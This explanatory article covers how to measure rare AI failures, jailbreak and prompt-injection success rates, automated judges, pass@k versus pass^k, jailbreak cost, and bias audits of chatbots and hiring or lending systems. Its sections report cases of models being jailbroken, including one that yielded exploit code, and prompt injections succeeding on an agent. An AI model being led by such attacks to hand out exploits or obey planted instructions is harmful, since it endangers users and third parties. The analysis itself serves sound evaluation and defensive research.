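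Angell and colleagues measured how far the two rates can diverge. They gave five small language models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing a deceptive email to obtain someone's bank details, and used no jailbreaks. They took one answer to each request with randomness turned off, then 10,000 answers to each with it turned on. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
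|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that drew at least one answer judged harmful, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request that produces one harmful answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted. So does a request that never produces one, if the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000. Quoting only the right-hand column would make the models look far more dangerous in ordinary use than they are, while quoting only the other column would hide that many refusals are unreliable.

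Repeating one prompt thousands of times gives a failure rate for that wording only. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer the original harmfully about once in eight million tries, but the worst paraphrase 28% of the time. Because that was the worst of 25, most rewordings matter less. Still, a customer who wants to know how often the bot misstates the refund rule needs a test that covers the different ways customers ask about it.

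### Why failures found by searching are not random draws

In March, the shop's bot gave a false rule in 0.5% of its refund chats and in 10% of those about sale items. Suppose a tester who doesn't know these figures tries various questions until the bot makes a mistake about a sale item. She then asks 40 more questions about sale items, and the bot gets four wrong. The exact confidence interval for this result is 3% to 24%, which is a reasonable estimate for questions about sale items but far too high for refund questions in general. A confidence interval accounts for chance in random sampling but not for a tester's decision to look where she expects failures.

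More questions of the same kind won't help either. If she asks another 4,000 about sale items, the interval will narrow but stay centered near 10%, no closer to 0.5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes gaps in evidence that more data can close from those it can't.

A search may also produce prompts that no customer would type. Jones and colleagues point out that optimising a prompt to trigger a behaviour can reveal cases too rare to come up in practice, and can miss common ones that the search doesn't cover. So we can't apply the rule of three to 500 failed attacks as if they were 500 ordinary uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, because bugs often escape notice, especially when the team has limited access or resources. The results also depend on who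 is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds of attack they try.

Testers can still turn failures from a search into a rate if they know exactly how much the search raised the odds of each one. Angell and colleagues do this with *importance sampling*. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe version. If the original was 1,000 times less likely to write an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Fifty such answers in 500 samples would add up to 0.05 failures in 500, or one in 10,000. They could estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples, and their method matched the estimates from ordinary repetition while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the method requires access to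 the model's internal workings, and nobody can calculate such weights for screenshots from strangers.

### What a search can still prove about rates

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) worked out what an auditor can conclude if she chooses each case based on earlier results and stops whenever she likes. She can't estimate the system's average performance this way, but she can test the claim that the system meets a minimum standard in *every* group of cases above a certain size (at least 5% of all cases in their experiments).

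Their method treats the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the shop claims that its bot answers at least 90% of questions correctly in every such group, and the auditor suspects that it answers only 70% correctly in one of them. She starts with an imaginary dollar and stakes all her money on each answer. A wrong answer has a probability of 30% if she is right and 10% if the bot only just meets the standard, so it multiplies her money by 0.3/0.1, or 3. A correct answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the bot is right exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 1, and she can't expect to make a profit however she picks her groups.

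If the shop's claim is true, the chance that her money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most one in 20. If it does, she can reject the claim at the usual 5% level, even though she never planned how many questions to ask. Four wrong answers in nine questions would be enough, turning her one dollar into about 23 dollars.

The auditor may choose any group that is large enough, but she has to draw the questions at random from within it, so she can't use a trick question she wrote herself. If she wins, she has also found a minimum for the overall error rate, though not a maximum. A bot that gets more than 10% of answers wrong in a group that makes up at least 5% of refund chats must get more than 0.5% of refund chats wrong overall.

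Zhou and colleagues also test the opposite claim, that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set number of cases. If she can reject that claim, the system passes her audit. Passing shows that the system meets the standard for every group only if her strategy would eventually have found any group that fell short. In simulations where the researchers made a model worse at chemistry questions, auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance often passed the faulty model. An auditor who already knew where the fault was could detect it with 15 to 25 cases.

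Zhou and colleagues then audited a real system that uses a language model to extract facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing or substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, which met the 83% standard they set, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, so it missed the standard in at least one category. An automated auditor used each result to focus on the weak categories, and it detected the problem with fewer cases than the other methods that had no prior information about which categories were weak.

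### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Jones and colleagues tried to predict rare failures from tests too small to contain any. They estimated the elicitation probability of each test query and looked at how the highest ones rose as the number of queries grew. If the worst of 10 queries produces a failure once in 10^8 tries and the worst of 100 does so once in 10^4, multiplying the number of queries by ten has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst of 1,000 queries will produce a failure once in 10^2 tries, and the worst of 10,000 once in ten. Jones and colleagues transformed the ten highest values in the test so that this kind of pattern becomes a straight line, fitted a line to them, and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

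The tests used requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the method used 900 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% underestimated the danger. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones, underestimated the danger in 72% of its forecasts.

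Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, because researchers can calculate that without waiting for the model to write it. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They forecast whether any query would produce useful instructions more than half the time, and they were right in 75% of cases.

The forecasts assume that future queries will resemble those in the test, so they may fail if users start asking new kinds of questions or attackers adapt to the model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues make the test more realistic by taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details and having the new model write the next reply. Researchers outside a company rarely have such records, but OpenAI found that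 WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, can partly replace them. For 95% of the predictions based on WildChat, the true rate in OpenAI's deployed systems was within a factor of about 11 of the predicted rate. That margin is wide, but it is narrow enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in ten from one in a million.

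## What does one successful jailbreak leave open?

One successful jailbreak proves that someone can get past a model's safeguards, at least for one request to one version of the model. It leaves open how reliably the jailbreak works, which other requests it works on, how much effort it takes, and whether the model is less safe than its competitors.

These gaps mattered in June 2026, when a single report led to the suspension of a leading model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model on 12 June, three days after their release. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended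 both models for everyone.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a large interest in the outcome. If the account is right, the bypass was real but gave an attacker only what other models would also have supplied.

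Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale has four criteria, and one success isn't enough to score a jailbreak on any of them.

| Criterion | Question | What an assessor needs besides the success |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | The same task tried with those tools |
| Breadth | How many different tasks does it work on? | Tests on other requests |
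| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | A record of failed attempts and of the work involved |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Knowledge of who has it and where it has appeared |

The score for capability gain can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had gotten a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same output would score zero today.

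### What an attack success rate counts

To measure how reliably a jailbreak works, researchers try it on a list of prohibited requests and report an *attack success rate*. The name suggests the share of attempts that succeed. In a common version, however, it is the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds:

attack success rate = requests on which at least one of *K* attempts worked ÷ all requests tested

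The rate is therefore the share of requests on which the jailbreak worked at least once in *K* attempts. Each success is an existence finding, so the rate doesn't tell us how many attempts failed.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a jailbreak that has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success is about 60% over 90 attempts and about 98% over 400. Suppose a researcher makes 90 attempts on each of 50 requests, or 4,500 in all. She should expect about 45 successes, spread over about 30 of the requests. She can truthfully report a success rate of about 1% (the share of attempts that succeeded) or about 60% (the share of requests with at least one success).

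In practice, some requests are much harder to get through than others, and these differences determine how quickly the rate rises. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance of success vary from request to request according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large *N*, the share of requests that have resisted all *N* attempts is then approximately:

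*C* ÷ *N*^*α*

*C* and *α* are constants that depend on the jailbreak, the model, the judge and the list of requests. If *α* is 0.5, going from 100 attempts to 400 halves the share of requests for which every attempt has failed. An *α* of 0.1 means that many requests have almost no chance of success, and the same increase in attempts reduces that share by only 13%. Feng and colleagues estimated *α* from 100 attempts per request and predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

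Which of two jailbreaks works better can depend on the number of attempts. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, one jailbreak did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

A prompt injection test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the setting matters. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. VentureBeat reports that the attack failed on all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success in every case, success within 200 attempts would be practically certain, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

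Researchers disagree about how many attempts a test needs. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) found that about three answers per request revealed most of the harmful behaviour they could observe. But they used very small models and took at most five answers per request. Three answers have only a 3% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 100 answers.

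### How the judge changes the rate

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack on three models whose weights anyone can download: Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They used the same 50 harmful requests for each attack and model, and compared three automated judges. The first judge counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which followed written criteria to assess whether the answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

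A separate experiment tested Llama 2 without a jailbreak, sending it each of the 50 requests 100 times in the original wording.

| Test | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B with written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class of attack, averaged over three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Unchanged requests, 100 answers each, Llama 2 only | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The class of attack in the top row ranked first of the eight under two judges and last under Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 merely restated the request. These answers contain no refusal, so the phrase-matching judge counts them as successes, although they give an attacker nothing. Differences in strictness don't fully explain the judges' disagreement, because on another attack the classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while Qwen3-30B found 56.

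As in Angell and colleagues' test, the 50% in the bottom row is the share of requests with at least one success, so as few as 25 of the 5,000 answers may have been harmful. When Llama 2 answered each unchanged request only once, the success rate was zero according to all three judges. One of the researchers informally checked the answers and estimated that about 42% of requests had a real success.

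A judge's false alarms also add up over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each attempt, about 39.5% of requests would be wrongly marked as successes at least once in 50 attempts.

Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and all three models are small. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the full experiment only once and did not check Qwen3-30B's accuracy as a judge. Their figures show a measurement problem, but we can't infer from them how vulnerable today's leading models are.

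The same judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned "harmful" ten times in a row. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single check. The difference disappeared when they turned off the judge's randomness, so it came entirely from the judge.

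Researchers who test current models face these errors too. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The researchers had every apparent success judged again, which removes false alarms but can't recover successes that the original judge missed, so rechecking can only lower the measured success rate.

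People can disagree about a single case for the same reasons. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5. Anthropic said the others contained only general information that was already public. Whether those other answers count as successes depends on whether "success" means getting any answer or a useful one.

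### When can we compare two rates?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that we can't conclude a jailbreak with a 65% success rate is more effective than one with a 40% rate until we know what each rate estimates. Researchers have to specify which requests and attacks they want to draw conclusions about, what counts as success, and how they combine several attempts into one result per request. Without these choices, the 65% applies only to the test that produced it.

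Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first is *conceptual coherence*, which means that the quantities the rates estimate must be worth comparing. The second is *measurement validity*, which means that each rate must accurately measure what it is supposed to measure.

A published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 failed the test of coherence. It reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an established one, and concluded that the new method was more effective. But the new method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the established one had only one. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per answer gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. A larger sample would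 not make the two rates comparable, because they measure different things.

Chouldechova and colleagues also examined a study that tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 attempts per request. The best jailbreak reached a success rate of 88% on Llama 2. When they sent the original requests to the same model 50 times each, without a jailbreak, they reached 83% at one randomness setting. They used a different judge, so the five-point gap is not exact. Still, most of the 88% may have come from the number of attempts, and researchers should give the unchanged requests the same number before crediting the jailbreak.

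Validity can fail even when two tests use the same judge. If a judge catches a share *h* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless answers, and the true success rate is *r*, the expected reported rate is:

*h* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose a jailbreak really works half the time on each of two models. On model A's answers, the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of harmless answers, so the reported rate is 46%. On model B's answers, the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet B looks less safe than A.

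The choice of judge can reverse which of two models appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave the same jailbreak a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

Some rankings are more robust. Monteuuis and colleagues found that three attacks kept the same order however many times the judge had to agree, although all the rates fell. But Nguyen and colleagues reversed the order of two attacks on Vicuna by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. One attack led 64% to 32% under the original settings and trailed 16% to 66% under the new ones. They changed both at once, so we can't tell how much of the reversal came from the number of attempts alone.

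Companies' published figures often can't be compared. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reports how often prompt injections succeed on one test after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, while OpenAI gives a single score on an internal test of known attacks. A buyer can't use these figures to decide which company's model is safer.

### At least once, or every time?

Two measures from tests of AI agents distinguish succeeding at least once from succeeding every time. *pass@k*, commonly used for code generation, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*.

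For a success probability of 90%, the two measures start out equal and then move in opposite directions.

| Attempts (*k*) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 59% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 12% |

Suppose a safeguard has a 90% chance of blocking a prohibited request. The defender needs it to work every time, so she should look at pass^k, which is only 12% for 20 attempts. The attacker needs only one bypass, so the relevant measure for him is pass@k, calculated with his 10% chance of success on each attempt. Over 20 attempts it is 88%, which is 100% minus the defender's 12%.

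For an ordinary user, the right measure depends on whether she can recognise a good answer. A programmer who can test code before using it may be happy with one success in five attempts. A customer who asks a shop's bot about a refund can't tell a false rule from a true one, and she usually asks only once, so she should care about the success rate on a single attempt. If she relies on the bot for every return, the better measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

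In a real test, *p* is unknown and differs between tasks. Yao and colleagues therefore run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If an agent succeeds on 18 of 20 runs of a task, its pass^5 is C(18, 5) ÷ C(20, 5), or about 55%. Pass@k is 1 minus the share of groups that contain only failures. This agent failed only twice, so every group of five includes a success and its pass@5 is 100%.

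Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, applied both measures to 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and changing bookings. They gave each model 20 attempts at every task and checked whether the company's records ended up correct. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.70% of attempts. It completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time. A seller could truthfully say that the model can do nearly nine in ten of the tasks, even though a company could rely on it for only about one in ten.

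Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of single attempts and completed 47.53% of the tasks all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have completed only about 0.03% of the tasks all 20 times. Its successes were therefore concentrated in particular tasks. On the tasks it failed at least once, it succeeded on about 36% of attempts. Kimi-K3 was less consistent, succeeding on 57.37% of single attempts and completing 17.60% of the tasks all 20 times.

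### How much effort does a jailbreak take?

Attackers have limited time and money, so researchers can also compare models by how much time and money a jailbreak takes. Knowing that at least one attempt succeeded is often not enough to tell models apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that testers at the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every leading system they tried, but that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

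The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would need to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed by a factor of more than 100. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less. The $14,000 estimate covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried, and someone with a better method might spend less.

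The effort a jailbreak takes also depends on the request. Davies reported that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Jailbreaking one model in ten minutes and another in five hours therefore shows that the second is safer only if the tester asked both for the same thing.

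## Why does a claim of bias need rates?

A tester has to send two models the same requests to find out whether one is easier to jailbreak. Showing that a system is biased against a group of people requires a similar comparison. *Systematic bias* is a difference in outcomes between groups when other relevant things are equal. Software that rejects women more often than equally qualified men is biased in this sense, even if no one intended it.

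Suppose a company's software rejects a woman who meets every requirement in the job advertisement. Her rejection alone doesn't show that the software is biased by sex, because it might wrongly reject qualified men just as often. If it wrongly rejects 10% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men, it is a poor tool but not biased by sex, whereas it is biased if it wrongly rejects 10% of the women and 2% of the men.

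People who agree on the rates may still disagree about which factors a comparison should hold equal. A bank may want to compare only women and men with equal incomes, while a critic may want to compare all women and men because they see unequal pay as part of the problem. Both comparisons can be correct because they answer different questions.

### A fair scorer that produces unfair-looking pairs

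AI systems that score job applications often give the same application different scores. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had several models score 572 unchanged CVs from 0 to 100, seven times each. The standard deviation of the scores for the same CV, which measures how far they typically fell from their average, was 4.11 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 1.43 points for its GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers also averaged each CV's seven scores and listed the top five candidates for each job. In a typical run, 29.6% of the candidates on Luna's list missed the top five.

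Suppose a scorer ignores names but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. A company gives it 1,000 pairs of identical résumés, one with a woman's name and one with a man's. Every résumé deserves 74 points, and the pass mark is 70. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 16% of the résumés will fail by chance. The table compares this scorer with one that also takes a point off every woman's score.

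| Result for the pair | Fair scorer | Scorer that takes a point off women |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 708 | 651 |
| Only the man passes | 133 | 191 |
| Only the woman passes | 133 | 123 |
| Both fail | 25 | 36 |

A critic could find 133 pairs in which the fair scorer passed a man and failed a woman with the same résumé. Each would look damning in a screenshot, but another 133 pairs would support the opposite accusation. No single pair can reveal the other scorer's bias, which shows only in the imbalance between 191 pairs in one direction and 123 in the other.

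Even a pair chosen at random is weak evidence. The biased scorer is about 1.4 times as likely as the fair one to pass only the man, so someone who thought the two scorers equally likely should raise the probability of bias from 50% to 59%. If the critic searched until she found such a pair, she should hardly change her mind, because she would have found one with either scorer. Testing 20 pairs isn't much better, because the biased scorer would pass only the man about four times and only the woman two or three times, and a fair scorer often produces a similar split by chance.

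### What a matched pair adds

The two résumés in this example form a *matched pair*, two inputs that differ only in the group. Matching rules out the explanation that the man was better qualified. Economists used the method on human employers long before anyone used it on language models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, describe a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. But employers ignored most applications whatever the name, so the gap was only about three percentage points, and a single pair would usually have received no callbacks.

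With an AI system, a tester can score each résumé in one pair 100 times and average out the randomness, but the result applies only to that résumé and those two names. Ul Haq and colleagues point out that a name can also suggest nationality, social class or age, so a tester who wants to isolate race or sex needs many names as well as many résumés.

The comparison must be with another group, because any change to a CV can affect its score. Ul Haq and colleagues also tested Laya, a small model that always gives the same CV the same score. Adding a line at the top of each CV stating that the candidate was male lowered the CV by an average of 1.26 places in Laya's ranking, and a line stating that the candidate was female lowered it by 1.15 places. Without the second figure, the first would look like bias against men.

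Researchers can compare unmatched applications without noticing. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) seemed to find that rewording their instructions disadvantaged Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. They then realised that the Black and White names in this part of the test had appeared on different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

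The form of the question can also change the measured rate. *Beyond the Name* (2026) describes tests that made models choose between two matched résumés. The models overwhelmingly chose whichever came first, and some groups appeared to be selected only 39% as often as candidates with Anglo names. When the models were allowed to declare a tie, seven of the nine models did so in at least 94% of cases, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

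Matched pairs can also miss real bias. Suppose a scorer marks down career breaks, and women take more of them. Swapping a man's name for a woman's on the same résumé would not change the score, even though the scorer rejects a larger share of women. To find this kind of bias, we need the outcomes of real applicants, and we have to decide whether a career break is a relevant difference.

### The Apple Card

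Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019. That November, the tech entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property in common. He blamed sex discrimination and said that a customer service agent couldn't explain the algorithm's decision. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, although the couple had no separate accounts or assets, according to PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*.

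Within days, Goldman Sachs reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'. This must have looked like an admission to many people. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

The regulator looked for two kinds of discrimination that lending law recognises. *Disparate treatment* is the intentional use of a prohibited characteristic, such as sex, in a lending decision, for example by giving women lower credit limits. *Disparate impact* occurs when a policy that appears neutral produces unequal outcomes for a protected group, as might happen if a rule penalises something more common among women.

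To check for disparate treatment, investigators read several thousand pages of records and interviewed witnesses and people who had complained. They found no policy of giving women lower limits and no evidence that the bank had intentionally judged women by a different standard. To check for disparate impact, they obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch to the first complaints. They used regression analysis to estimate whether women and men got different outcomes after accounting for differences in their finances. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the regulator found no violation of fair lending law.

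The regulator also asked the bank to explain its decision for each person who had complained of discrimination. Each time, the bank could point to lawful factors such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments. Lenders consider each person's own borrowing record as well as shared finances, and these records often differed between spouses, many of whom believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal limits. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had just one. A joint bank account therefore didn't make a husband and wife a matched pair.

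The regulator still criticised the bank's lack of transparency and its customer service. Federal law requires a lender to explain why it refused credit, but not why it set a low limit, so customers with surprisingly low limits had little way of finding out the reason. The bank had also made them wait six months to appeal, a rule it dropped after the complaints. Apple and Goldman Sachs later published an explanation of how they assess applicants, and launched a programme to help people they had turned down improve their credit.

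The regulator also warned that its finding did not show equal access to credit. Most of the people who complained had good credit and got less than they expected. People with worse access may never have applied. The information that lenders use can also carry past discrimination into new decisions. For example, payday lenders typically don't report when a customer repays a loan, but unpaid payday loans often appear on credit reports. A group that relies on these lenders can therefore have worse scores even if its members repay just as reliably. An analysis that compares only people with equal scores cannot detect this problem.

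The report doesn't give the regression's estimates or margins of error, so readers can't tell how small a gap the regression could have detected. Still, a review of nearly 400,000 applicants is much better evidence about the lender's general treatment of women than the cases of two famous couples. Couples in which the wife received the higher limit had no reason to post about discrimination against women, so even hundreds of similar posts would not have shown how often that happened.

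### Pronoun errors that a test confirmed

A striking example can also point to a real bias. In *Gender bias in ChatGPT*, posted in April 2023, the linguist Hadas Kotek shared conversations in which the OpenAI chatbot's replies resisted the idea that a doctor could be a woman. One reply even allowed for men getting pregnant. Another widely shared screenshot showed a ChatGPT reply to the effect that attorneys cannot be pregnant.

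The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested the models behind ChatGPT the same day. They used WinoBias, a collection of more than 1,600 sentences that researchers had built to measure this kind of bias. One sentence is "The lawyer hired the assistant because he needed help with many pending cases." The model has to say who needed help. The answer is the lawyer, both in this sentence and in a matching one that replaces "he" with "she". A model is biased on this test if it makes more mistakes when the correct answer goes against the stereotype.

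| Model | Wrong when the answer fits the stereotype | Wrong when it goes against the stereotype | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 34% | 22 points | 2.8 |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 26% | 18 points | 3.2 |

These figures, from AI Snake Oil's *Quantifying ChatGPT’s gender bias*, confirm the bias that the examples suggested. But the test contradicted speculation, also based on examples, that GPT-4 was much less biased than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds and its gap was four points smaller, but its bias was slightly larger when measured as a ratio. Anyone who calls one model "less biased" than another should therefore say which measure they mean.

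Kapoor and Narayanan warned that the test could not show how often people meet this bias in ordinary use, since few users ask chatbots to work out who "she" refers to. Requiring a one-word answer may also have increased the bias, because the models could not reply that a sentence was unclear. The models had probably seen WinoBias during training, which makes their mistakes more surprising. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) used different sentences to avoid this problem, and found that all four models tested were three to six times more likely to choose an occupation that matched the stereotype for the person's sex.

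### How often does a user's name change the answer?

OpenAI later measured bias in answers to real users' requests. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues took the opening messages of ChatGPT conversations and had six OpenAI models answer each as if the user had a typically male or typically female name. One of the six, GPT-4o, also judged whether the difference between two answers reflected a harmful stereotype.

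They had to account for the randomness in the answers. Suppose someone asks for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. A chatbot that picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name, has a 25% chance of giving a woman teaching projects and a man engineering projects when each asks once. This pair looks sexist, but the chatbot is also 25% likely to do the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

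net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that reverse it

For the unbiased chatbot, the result is 25% − 25%, or zero. The real ChatGPT answered one version of this request differently for "Ashley" and "Anthony", but the difference vanished when the researchers changed "suggest 5 simple projects" to "suggest some simple projects".

The net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model in a random sample of English requests. It was higher when users asked for a story, a more open-ended task, and exceeded 2% there for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. In GPT-4o mini's answers, pairs that reversed a stereotype were about a tenth as common as pairs that fitted one, so chance cannot explain most of the stereotyped pairs.

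A user who receives a stereotyped story can't know what the chatbot would have written for someone else, so a small bias can affect many people without any of them having evidence of it. The study has weaknesses, though. OpenAI tested its own models on private conversations, which outsiders can't examine. GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human raters closely for gender but less well for race, so the gender figures are more reliable.

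### What tests of newer models find

Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models the role of a hiring manager and showed each one 24,024 matched pairs of candidates. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively White or distinctively Black. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model and release year | Callback for the White name only | Callback for the Black name only | Gap in callback rates |
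|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.12 points in favour of White names |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 0.14 points in favour of Black names |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 511 | 895 | 1.60 points in favour of Black names |

If a model favours neither group, each pair with a split result is like the toss of a fair coin. GPT-5.4-mini's 871 and 904 are what we'd expect from 1,775 tosses, but a fair coin would practically never produce a split of 953 to 443. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White names. Nine of the other thirteen significantly favoured Black names, though two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

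Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names more than any other model did, yet it also produced the most pairs in which only the White candidate got a callback (1,460). All of these examples are genuine, but someone who judged the model by them alone could easily conclude that it favoured White names.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, credit files and descriptions of emergency patients. Across 40,726 requests, none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by an average of 0.11 places, at least as large an effect as any they measured for race or sex. They used only names to indicate race and sex, and they could not rule out small effects, especially when models ranked credit applicants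 or patients.

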